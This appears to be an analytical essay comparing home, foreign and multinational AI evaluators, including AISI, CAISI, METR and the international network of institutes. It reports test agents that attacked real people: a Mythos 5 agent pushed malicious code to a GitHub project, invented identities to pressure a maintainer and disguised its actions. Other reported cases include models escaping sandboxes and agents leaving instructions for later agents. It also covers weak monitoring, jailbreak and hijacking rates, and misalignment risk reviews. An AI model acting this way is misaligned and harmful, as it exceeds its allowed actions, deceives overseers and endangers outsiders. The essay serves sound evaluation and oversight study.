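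Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI went without access for 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access was at least a month. They still see AISI as a possible "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Britain looks more neutral about an American model than China would. But AISI needs American permission to see the model, which may make it hard for AISI to convince China.

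Losing a foreign evaluator can add substantial risk even when it is worse at finding faults than the home evaluator. In the earlier worked example, relying on the home evaluator alone nearly doubled the remaining risk, assuming the two evaluators' errors were independent.

Later in October AISI published its investigation of the July incident and two studies of biological AI, one of which tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. AISI did not describe any of these as a test of an unreleased model, so they give little evidence of how fully its early access returned. Early access is also only one part of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how developers and others audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents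 afterwards, and how each of these could get worse.

### Agents that attacked real people

Between the two interruptions, AISI had a serious accident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks where an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. To test the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

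On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. One agent, running on Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It had researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

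Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because an agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to misbehave would be.

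AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. Neither AISI's network controls nor its monitoring had stopped the agent before then. AISI accepted part of the blame for the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

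AISI had described a warning sign in its July post on cheating. A model given a test that was accidentally impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but it showed that a persistent model with internet access would use that access in ways the testers hadn't planned for.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they ran, and a review of the design of the tests and their environment. On 1 October it said it had made all three, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its work, though some security improvements remained.

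The pause makes the effect of the September request harder to estimate. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 while AISI's most dangerous cyber tests were suspended, so AISI could not have run all its tests on it even if Anthropic had handed the model over. The official quoted by Politico gave reasons for the request but did not mention the accident.

An evaluator from the developer's own country would probably not have been safer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others. All four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that one partner had built for Anthropic. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and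 found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed more incidents on the same day as AISI. The common causes were capable agents, open internet connections and missing safeguards, none of which depends on the tester's nationality. Adding a foreign evaluator creates one more place where containment can fail, but adding a second American evaluator would do the same.

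### The same incident, examined twice

On 23 October, AISI published a technical investigation of the model's behaviour in the accident, after Anthropic had done its own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation and ran models in it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

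That second finding matters because a developer could otherwise dismiss the episode by saying the model thought it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. A developer has a commercial interest in the first explanation. An outside evaluator is useful whichever explanation is right, because it can keep the second under consideration until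 someone has tested it. The evaluator needs to be independent of Anthropic to do this, but it could be American.

### What American evaluators found

METR, a Californian non-profit, is the obvious comparison. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since at least October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) after seeing unredacted drafts. METR (2026) published two versions of a later review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the underlying report and wanted to cover the changes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the danger of agents going rogue inside the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

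Its harshest judgement came on 20 October. Anthropic had argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It based this on several claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that monitoring would probably catch most harmful behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known.

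METR's review was about as critical as it could be while agreeing with the conclusion. If the models were safe chiefly because they weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, the reassurance would no longer hold as they improved. The criticism came from an evaluator from Anthropic's own country that had worked under unfavourable terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

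Two weeks later METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to non-public data. It covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

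GPT-6 Astra allows a rougher comparison for OpenAI. The company published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, measured what the model could do. Astra succeeded in every attempt at a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success rate in finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, up from 85%. It could not defeat fully hardened targets. AISI examined what the model would do without permission, and reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI published this while the White House was still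 asking OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute, so the threat to its access doesn't seem to have made it timid.

### Why nationality is hard to isolate

METR's reviews are good evidence against a strong form of the first premise, that evaluators can't be trusted to criticise developers from their own country. METR, an American organisation, said publicly that a leading American company's safety case was inadequate. Anyone who wants a nationality rule because they believe Americans won't do this has to explain METR's criticism.

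The evidence against the claim that home *governments* are biased is weaker. METR is legally American, but unlike CAISI, it isn't part of the US government and has no mandate to promote American technology abroad. A fair test of government influence would compare separate reports by AISI and CAISI on the same American models. The joint reports of 2024 can't be used for this because the two institutes wrote them together.

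AISI and METR also did different jobs. AISI ran models and recorded what they did, while METR's October review assessed Anthropic's written argument that the models were safe. Either team could easily sound harsher because it had assessed more alarming material, which would have nothing to do with whether it was British or American. The published reviews may also be unrepresentative, because while Anthropic held a veto, the public could see only those it had chosen not to block. METR's October review shows that Anthropic let one severe criticism through, but not that it would always do so.

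Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic for its reviews to count as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The severity of the October review, published a month later, partly answers the charge of closeness, but not the objections about METR's size and its dependence on Anthropic's consent.

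All of these complaints could apply to a foreign evaluator. AISI recruited early leaders from Google DeepMind, opened an office in San Francisco, and depends on the companies' cooperation, as METR does. AISI and METR are also not fully separate from each other, since AISI planned to have METR review its July accident. This is a reasonable way to get outside scrutiny, but it means that the British institute and the American non-profit may be less independent in their judgements than their locations in different countries suggest.

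In a better test, a British and an American team would get the same unreleased model, access and computing budget, and each would commit to publishing before it saw the other's results. The comparison would have to cover many models, because two honest teams can reach different results on a single model. It would also have to include models from a British developer, so that each team tested some models from its own country and some from the other.

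Google DeepMind is American-owned but comes closest to being a British developer, since its headquarters are in London. AISI signed a wider research agreement with it in December 2025. Up to late October 2026, AISI's posts reporting results for a single developer's models included several on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and one on a Chinese model, but none on Google's. The reason may be innocent, such as Google releasing fewer models that worried AISI or agreeing to less publicity. But if AISI does go easier on a developer with a large London workforce, detailed results for Google's models would show it.

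## American government tests of Chinese models

CAISI is both a foreign evaluator of Chinese models and a rival one. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, and it compares models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with American models. Other evaluators who tested some of the same models for hacking ability mostly agreed with its findings. The rivalry is easier to see in what the US government chose to test and publish, and in how the Commerce Secretary described the first results, than in the test results.

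### What CAISI tested and found

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST's list of CAISI's duties also includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the systems of "adversaries", but not looking for American influence in American systems. Since CAISI took that name in June 2025, every evaluation NIST has listed of a particular developer's model has compared a Chinese model with American ones.

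| Chinese models | Published | Main comparison models | Hijacking tested? | Misuse tested? | Political content tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No | No | No |
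| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with AISI | July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | No | Cyber only | No |

NIST published the first results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

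The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow hostile instructions slipped into the material they were working on, such as an email. In simulations, some of these hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

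Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described CAISI's evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI". He concluded that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests can't support the claim about foreign AI, because CAISI had examined only three foreign models, all from one Chinese company.

The later reports are much drier. In December CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. When CAISI asked it political questions, it agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI described the model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in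 cyber. That slightly understates the improvement, because its score on one of the two cyber tests rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, though its score on the other didn't change.

### Turning test scores into months

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. To get one number out of many tests, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

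P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI calculates the lag in months by comparing these scores with the release dates of earlier American models.

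The formula assumes that a single ability determines performance on every test. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking gets one blended score, so whoever picks and weights the tests has a lot of influence over the measured lag. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight and reported that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 Pro was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported. It did worse on some that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so unpublished ones are a better test of ability, but outsiders have to rely on CAISI's account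 of the results.

### Results that favoured the Chinese models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports strengths as well as weaknesses, which makes it hard to read as an attack. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI's automated system devised, the model seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but not as long as the closed American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

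CAISI tried to get GLM-5.2's best performance. It used the settings that Z.ai recommended and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its set-up. For the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's custom prompt, without which the model would have scored 5–10% lower. An evaluator that wanted a low score could have left the prompt out, and few readers would have noticed.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test of exploit-writing, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting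 any of these tasks.

### Objections to the method and the motive

Hartford replied angrily to the DeepSeek report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the matter, but several of the objections are specific enough to check.

One criticism is that CAISI left out other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and so blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models generally share. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the headline figures are averages across the American models. The GLM-5.2 report made the comparison with other open models that Hartford wanted, and GLM-5.2 did well in it. But in that report's safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra protections switched on, and GLM-5.2 as it would run on a user's own computers. That is a fair comparison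 of what people use, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to behave better.

Hartford also objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. This seems right, and it still applies to the later reports. CAISI asked both GPT-5 and Chinese models about Chinese talking points, but a test that covers only Chinese propaganda will nearly always make the Chinese model look worse. A matching set of questions about American government claims would show whether the Chinese models were unusually partisan or just partisan in a different direction.

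Cost comparisons between DeepSeek and American models depend heavily on which American model is used. CAISI first reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). By May 2026 CAISI had found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. AISI's figures favor DeepSeek far more. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both results can be correct, because CAISI had excluded any American model that cost much more per token. That is sensible for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, but it removes the comparisons in which DeepSeek's advantage is largest.

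Other arguments in Hartford's essay are weaker. Hartford stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, but NIST didn't claim otherwise in its announcement, which was about hijacking, jailbreaks and political content. Hartford also attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek's lower spending on safety training. That may well explain the weakness, but it still matters to someone building a product on the model.

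Chinese critics have also questioned the motive behind American threat assessments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The editors' introduction to a Chinese translation of its report, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), says that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. The deadline would also leave too little time for good testing. CAISI and AISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after its release, and even then had run only a few cyber tests.

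### Who decides what gets published

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House had removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

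Some of CAISI's supporters value its public reports on Chinese models. In his protest letter, Senator Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how capable these models are "compared to U.S. offerings", and asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, followed by reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Whatever the pause covered, it didn't delay reports on Chinese models for long.

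The choice of which results to publish matters more than any single score. If an office tests both countries' models but publishes full reports only on the foreign ones, readers will learn about the faults of Chinese models but not American ones, even if every number is accurate. Lutnick's claim of American dominance needs evidence about both countries' models. These reports include capability scores for American models, but CAISI has published few separate findings about those models' faults.

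### Checks by other evaluators

AISI provides the best check on CAISI's results because it tested two of the same models on its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, so the rival nation's evaluator was, if anything, slightly more generous than the British one.

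AISI found that V4 Pro lagged the frontier by five months on short tasks. On the long attacks, the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. The five-month lag is midway between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight, while the result on the long attacks is closer to CAISI's. The comparison is loose because AISI measured only hacking and CAISI measured five subjects.

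Z.ai's own results provide another check on CAISI's scores. The company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That puts the predecessor, GLM-5.2, below 27.2%. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on its own and 24% in joint tests with AISI, so CAISI can't have marked the model down by much. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

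Agreement between CAISI and AISI is weaker evidence than it seems because Britain is an American ally and CAISI ran its agents on Inspect, AISI's testing software. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up to them. If CAISI didn't either, both would have underestimated the models, and their results would still agree.

The safeguard findings have been checked less. *Security Stress Test*, by the non-profit FAR.AI, found V4 Pro's safeguards very easy to break, which is consistent with CAISI's findings on DeepSeek but concerns a later model. For GLM-5.3, the harshest figures come from Anthropic, a commercial competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and reported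 that the same attacks never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The private evaluator Irregular gave a more measured assessment. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the evaluator had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

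### Chinese comparisons with American models

Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in the results, also ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. It reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with the 83.8% that Mythos 5 scored at its launch, though a 0.7-point lead could easily be noise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai ranked its model behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. Z.ai and the American government therefore both rank American models ahead at writing exploits, and disagree mainly about the size of the gap.

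A Chinese state body would be a closer counterpart to CAISI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for AI models. But a Chinese institute that wanted to test Fable 5 with it couldn't download the model and would have to use a service that Anthropic controls, with the safeguards on. CAISI measured hacking ability in American models with those safeguards off. An honest Chinese evaluator would therefore probably underrate American models at hacking, and Americans might mistake the low ratings for hostility.

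### What downloadable weights change

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have interrupted its access as the White House interrupted AISI's access to American models. CAISI and AISI started testing Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. AISI planned to run its usual set once it could download the model.

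Leakage is also much less of a problem, because the developer has already released the weights that an evaluator might steal. Evaluators who run the model themselves also don't risk showing the developer their unpublished tests, as they would if they sent their questions through its service. But a report can still give attackers useful ideas, and an agent can still escape from a badly designed test, whoever owns the weights.

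Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on the same weights, so a rival that invents a result risks being caught. This holds only if the test is public and the set-up is the same. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Open weights make some evaluations less useful. Users can remove an open model's refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a measure only of how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model or fix the copies people already have. The most important tests of a dangerous model therefore still have to happen before release, and a foreign evaluator needs permission to run them.

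### Telling a hostile result from a true one

CAISI can be partisan and still be right about Chinese models. A rule that required only a foreign evaluator would accept CAISI for every Chinese model and a Chinese ministry for every American one, even though the two countries are rivals and neither evaluator is neutral.

An evaluator from a rival nation may want a model's hacking score to be either high or low. An official who wants to show that American AI dominates would like Chinese models to score low, while one who wants to restrict those models would like them to score high. Lutnick used DeepSeek's weakness as a reason to avoid it, and Anthropic used GLM-5.3's strength as a reason to worry about it. The score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the evaluator was hostile.

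Errors that always run in the same direction would be better evidence of bias. If CAISI regularly placed Chinese models further behind than other evaluators did, using the same weights and similar budgets, there would be reason to question its method or motives. CAISI has passed this test so far on hacking ability, but very few models have been compared. Nobody has made a comparable check of its political findings, which are the easiest to slant because someone has to decide what counts as misleading. CAISI could ask American and Chinese models about both governments' claims, and have people from several countries mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

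The unpublished benchmarks need a different remedy. CAISI could give them to an institute in a country that has no large AI developer, which would run them on the same downloaded weights and publish whatever it found. Chinese evaluators could do the same with theirs. The two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). They could try this kind of exchange there fairly easily, since with open-weight models neither side would have to share any secrets except its test questions.

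## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

A team drawn from many countries might be more neutral than evaluators from any one country. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government AI institutes, published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, three institutes scored the same model up to nine points apart because they had set up the test differently. Nearly every member took part in the other two, but Singapore and Britain made most of the decisions about how to run and score them.

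### The members and the three exercises

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members still pursue national aims inside it. CAISI said in February 2026 that in the Network's discussions it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

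| Exercise | Models | Tests | Leaders | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, general questions in 14 languages | US, Britain, Singapore | The three leaders |
| Second, February 2025 (full report in June) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Singapore, Japan, Britain | The three leaders and Australia |
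| Third, July 2025 | Names withheld | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking | Singapore, Britain | The two leaders, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

The institutes ran the exercises to learn how to test together, not to determine whether a model was safe. The pilot and the second exercise's language tests used open-weight models, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission, whereas AISI needs it to test unreleased American models.

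In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Singapore tested two models in all ten languages, another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked the judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

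Agents did much worse in the third exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language in which an agent could commit fraud or leak private information. One agent passed 46% on average and the other 23%. Agents sometimes passed because they were incompetent. Canada's team found that agents were harder to hijack in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at using the tools that the hidden instructions called for, and the team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

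### How far the institutes agreed

The pilot gives the clearest comparison because three institutes published separate scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* contains the results for school mathematics problems and a reading test, which includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes things up.

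| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the first scores from Singapore and the United States were 6.5 points apart, even though both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each team's software picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these problems, the scores from Singapore and the United States almost matched.

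The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher with the American prompts than with the British ones.

Agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that have never compared results, because a team whose score differs from the others has much more reason to look for a mistake than a team whose score matches. An error in a shared test can also affect every team that uses it. In the third exercise, one hacking puzzle gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

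Marking caused more disagreement in the later exercises. In the second, the automated judge differed from human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In the third, the two automated judges differed from human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An automated judge can also react to cultural cues. Canada's team found that one gave different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition. The man had a Western name in the English version and an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

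Human markers disagreed too. Some marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess. They also had to decide, for example, whether it was wrong for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) list such disagreements among the problems that led them to run a further test of their own. Even within the third exercise's report, Canada's chapter gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1% and France's gives 60%, a gap of four or five tasks.

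Translation changed what the institutes were testing. Singapore's Hindi version of Kenya's fraud tasks replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, a sensible change that made the task slightly different. The right answer can also depend on a country's law. One prompt in the second exercise treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian marker noted that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A Canadian marker and one from a country where the poem was still protected could reach opposite verdicts without either being biased.

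### Why these gaps can hide national bias

Llama is made by Meta, an American company, and the American institute gave it the highest score on both tests in the table. According to the three teams' notes, differences in their prompts could explain this without any home-country bias. Without those notes, an outsider could not have told whether the higher scores came from the prompts or from bias.

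Testing models from several countries can separate national bias from differences in method. Suppose the American institute's methods usually produce higher scores than the British institute's, and it also adds *b* points for American models. The gap between the two institutes' scores is then the difference due to method plus *b* on an American model, but only the difference due to method on a French one. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives *b*.

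In practice the effect of method varies from model to model, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. If the gap between the institutes varies with a standard deviation of σ points, the number of models needed from each country is roughly

*n* = 2(2.8σ / *b*)²,

where 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance threshold. With σ at 5 points, which is plausible given the pilot's reading scores, detecting a bias of 2 points would take about 98 American models and 98 French ones. The pilot had one model. If the institutes agreed on their settings beforehand and σ fell to 1 point, about four models from each country would do.

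Agreeing on settings can, however, hide one kind of bias. An evaluator that wanted to favour a national champion could do so without falsifying a score, by working harder on the prompts for one model than for another. Identical settings would prevent this, so a standardised test could show no bias between two institutes even if their results would show plenty when each used its own methods. To catch this kind of bias, the institutes would have to run every model twice, once with common settings and once with their own, and record how much effort they put into each.

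The Network's practice of hiding model names also makes it harder to tell whether an evaluator's nationality matters. In the second exercise, France's institute marked both models' answers in French, which made it a home evaluator of Mistral's model and a foreign evaluator of Google's Gemma 2. But Vij and colleagues call the models A and B in the results, so readers can't check whether France marked the French model more leniently. Anonymity may have made it easier for governments to cooperate, but it removed some of the best available evidence on this question.

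### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues used the published record of all three exercises to code what each member did. They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They also divide design authority into setting the rules and contributing content, such as tasks or translations, under someone else's rules.

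The leaders of every exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain did both in all three exercises and held six of the eight leading roles. Australia ran tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran tests in one. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) credits the office with "deep technical expertise" and with being one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues found no record that the office had designed any of those tests.

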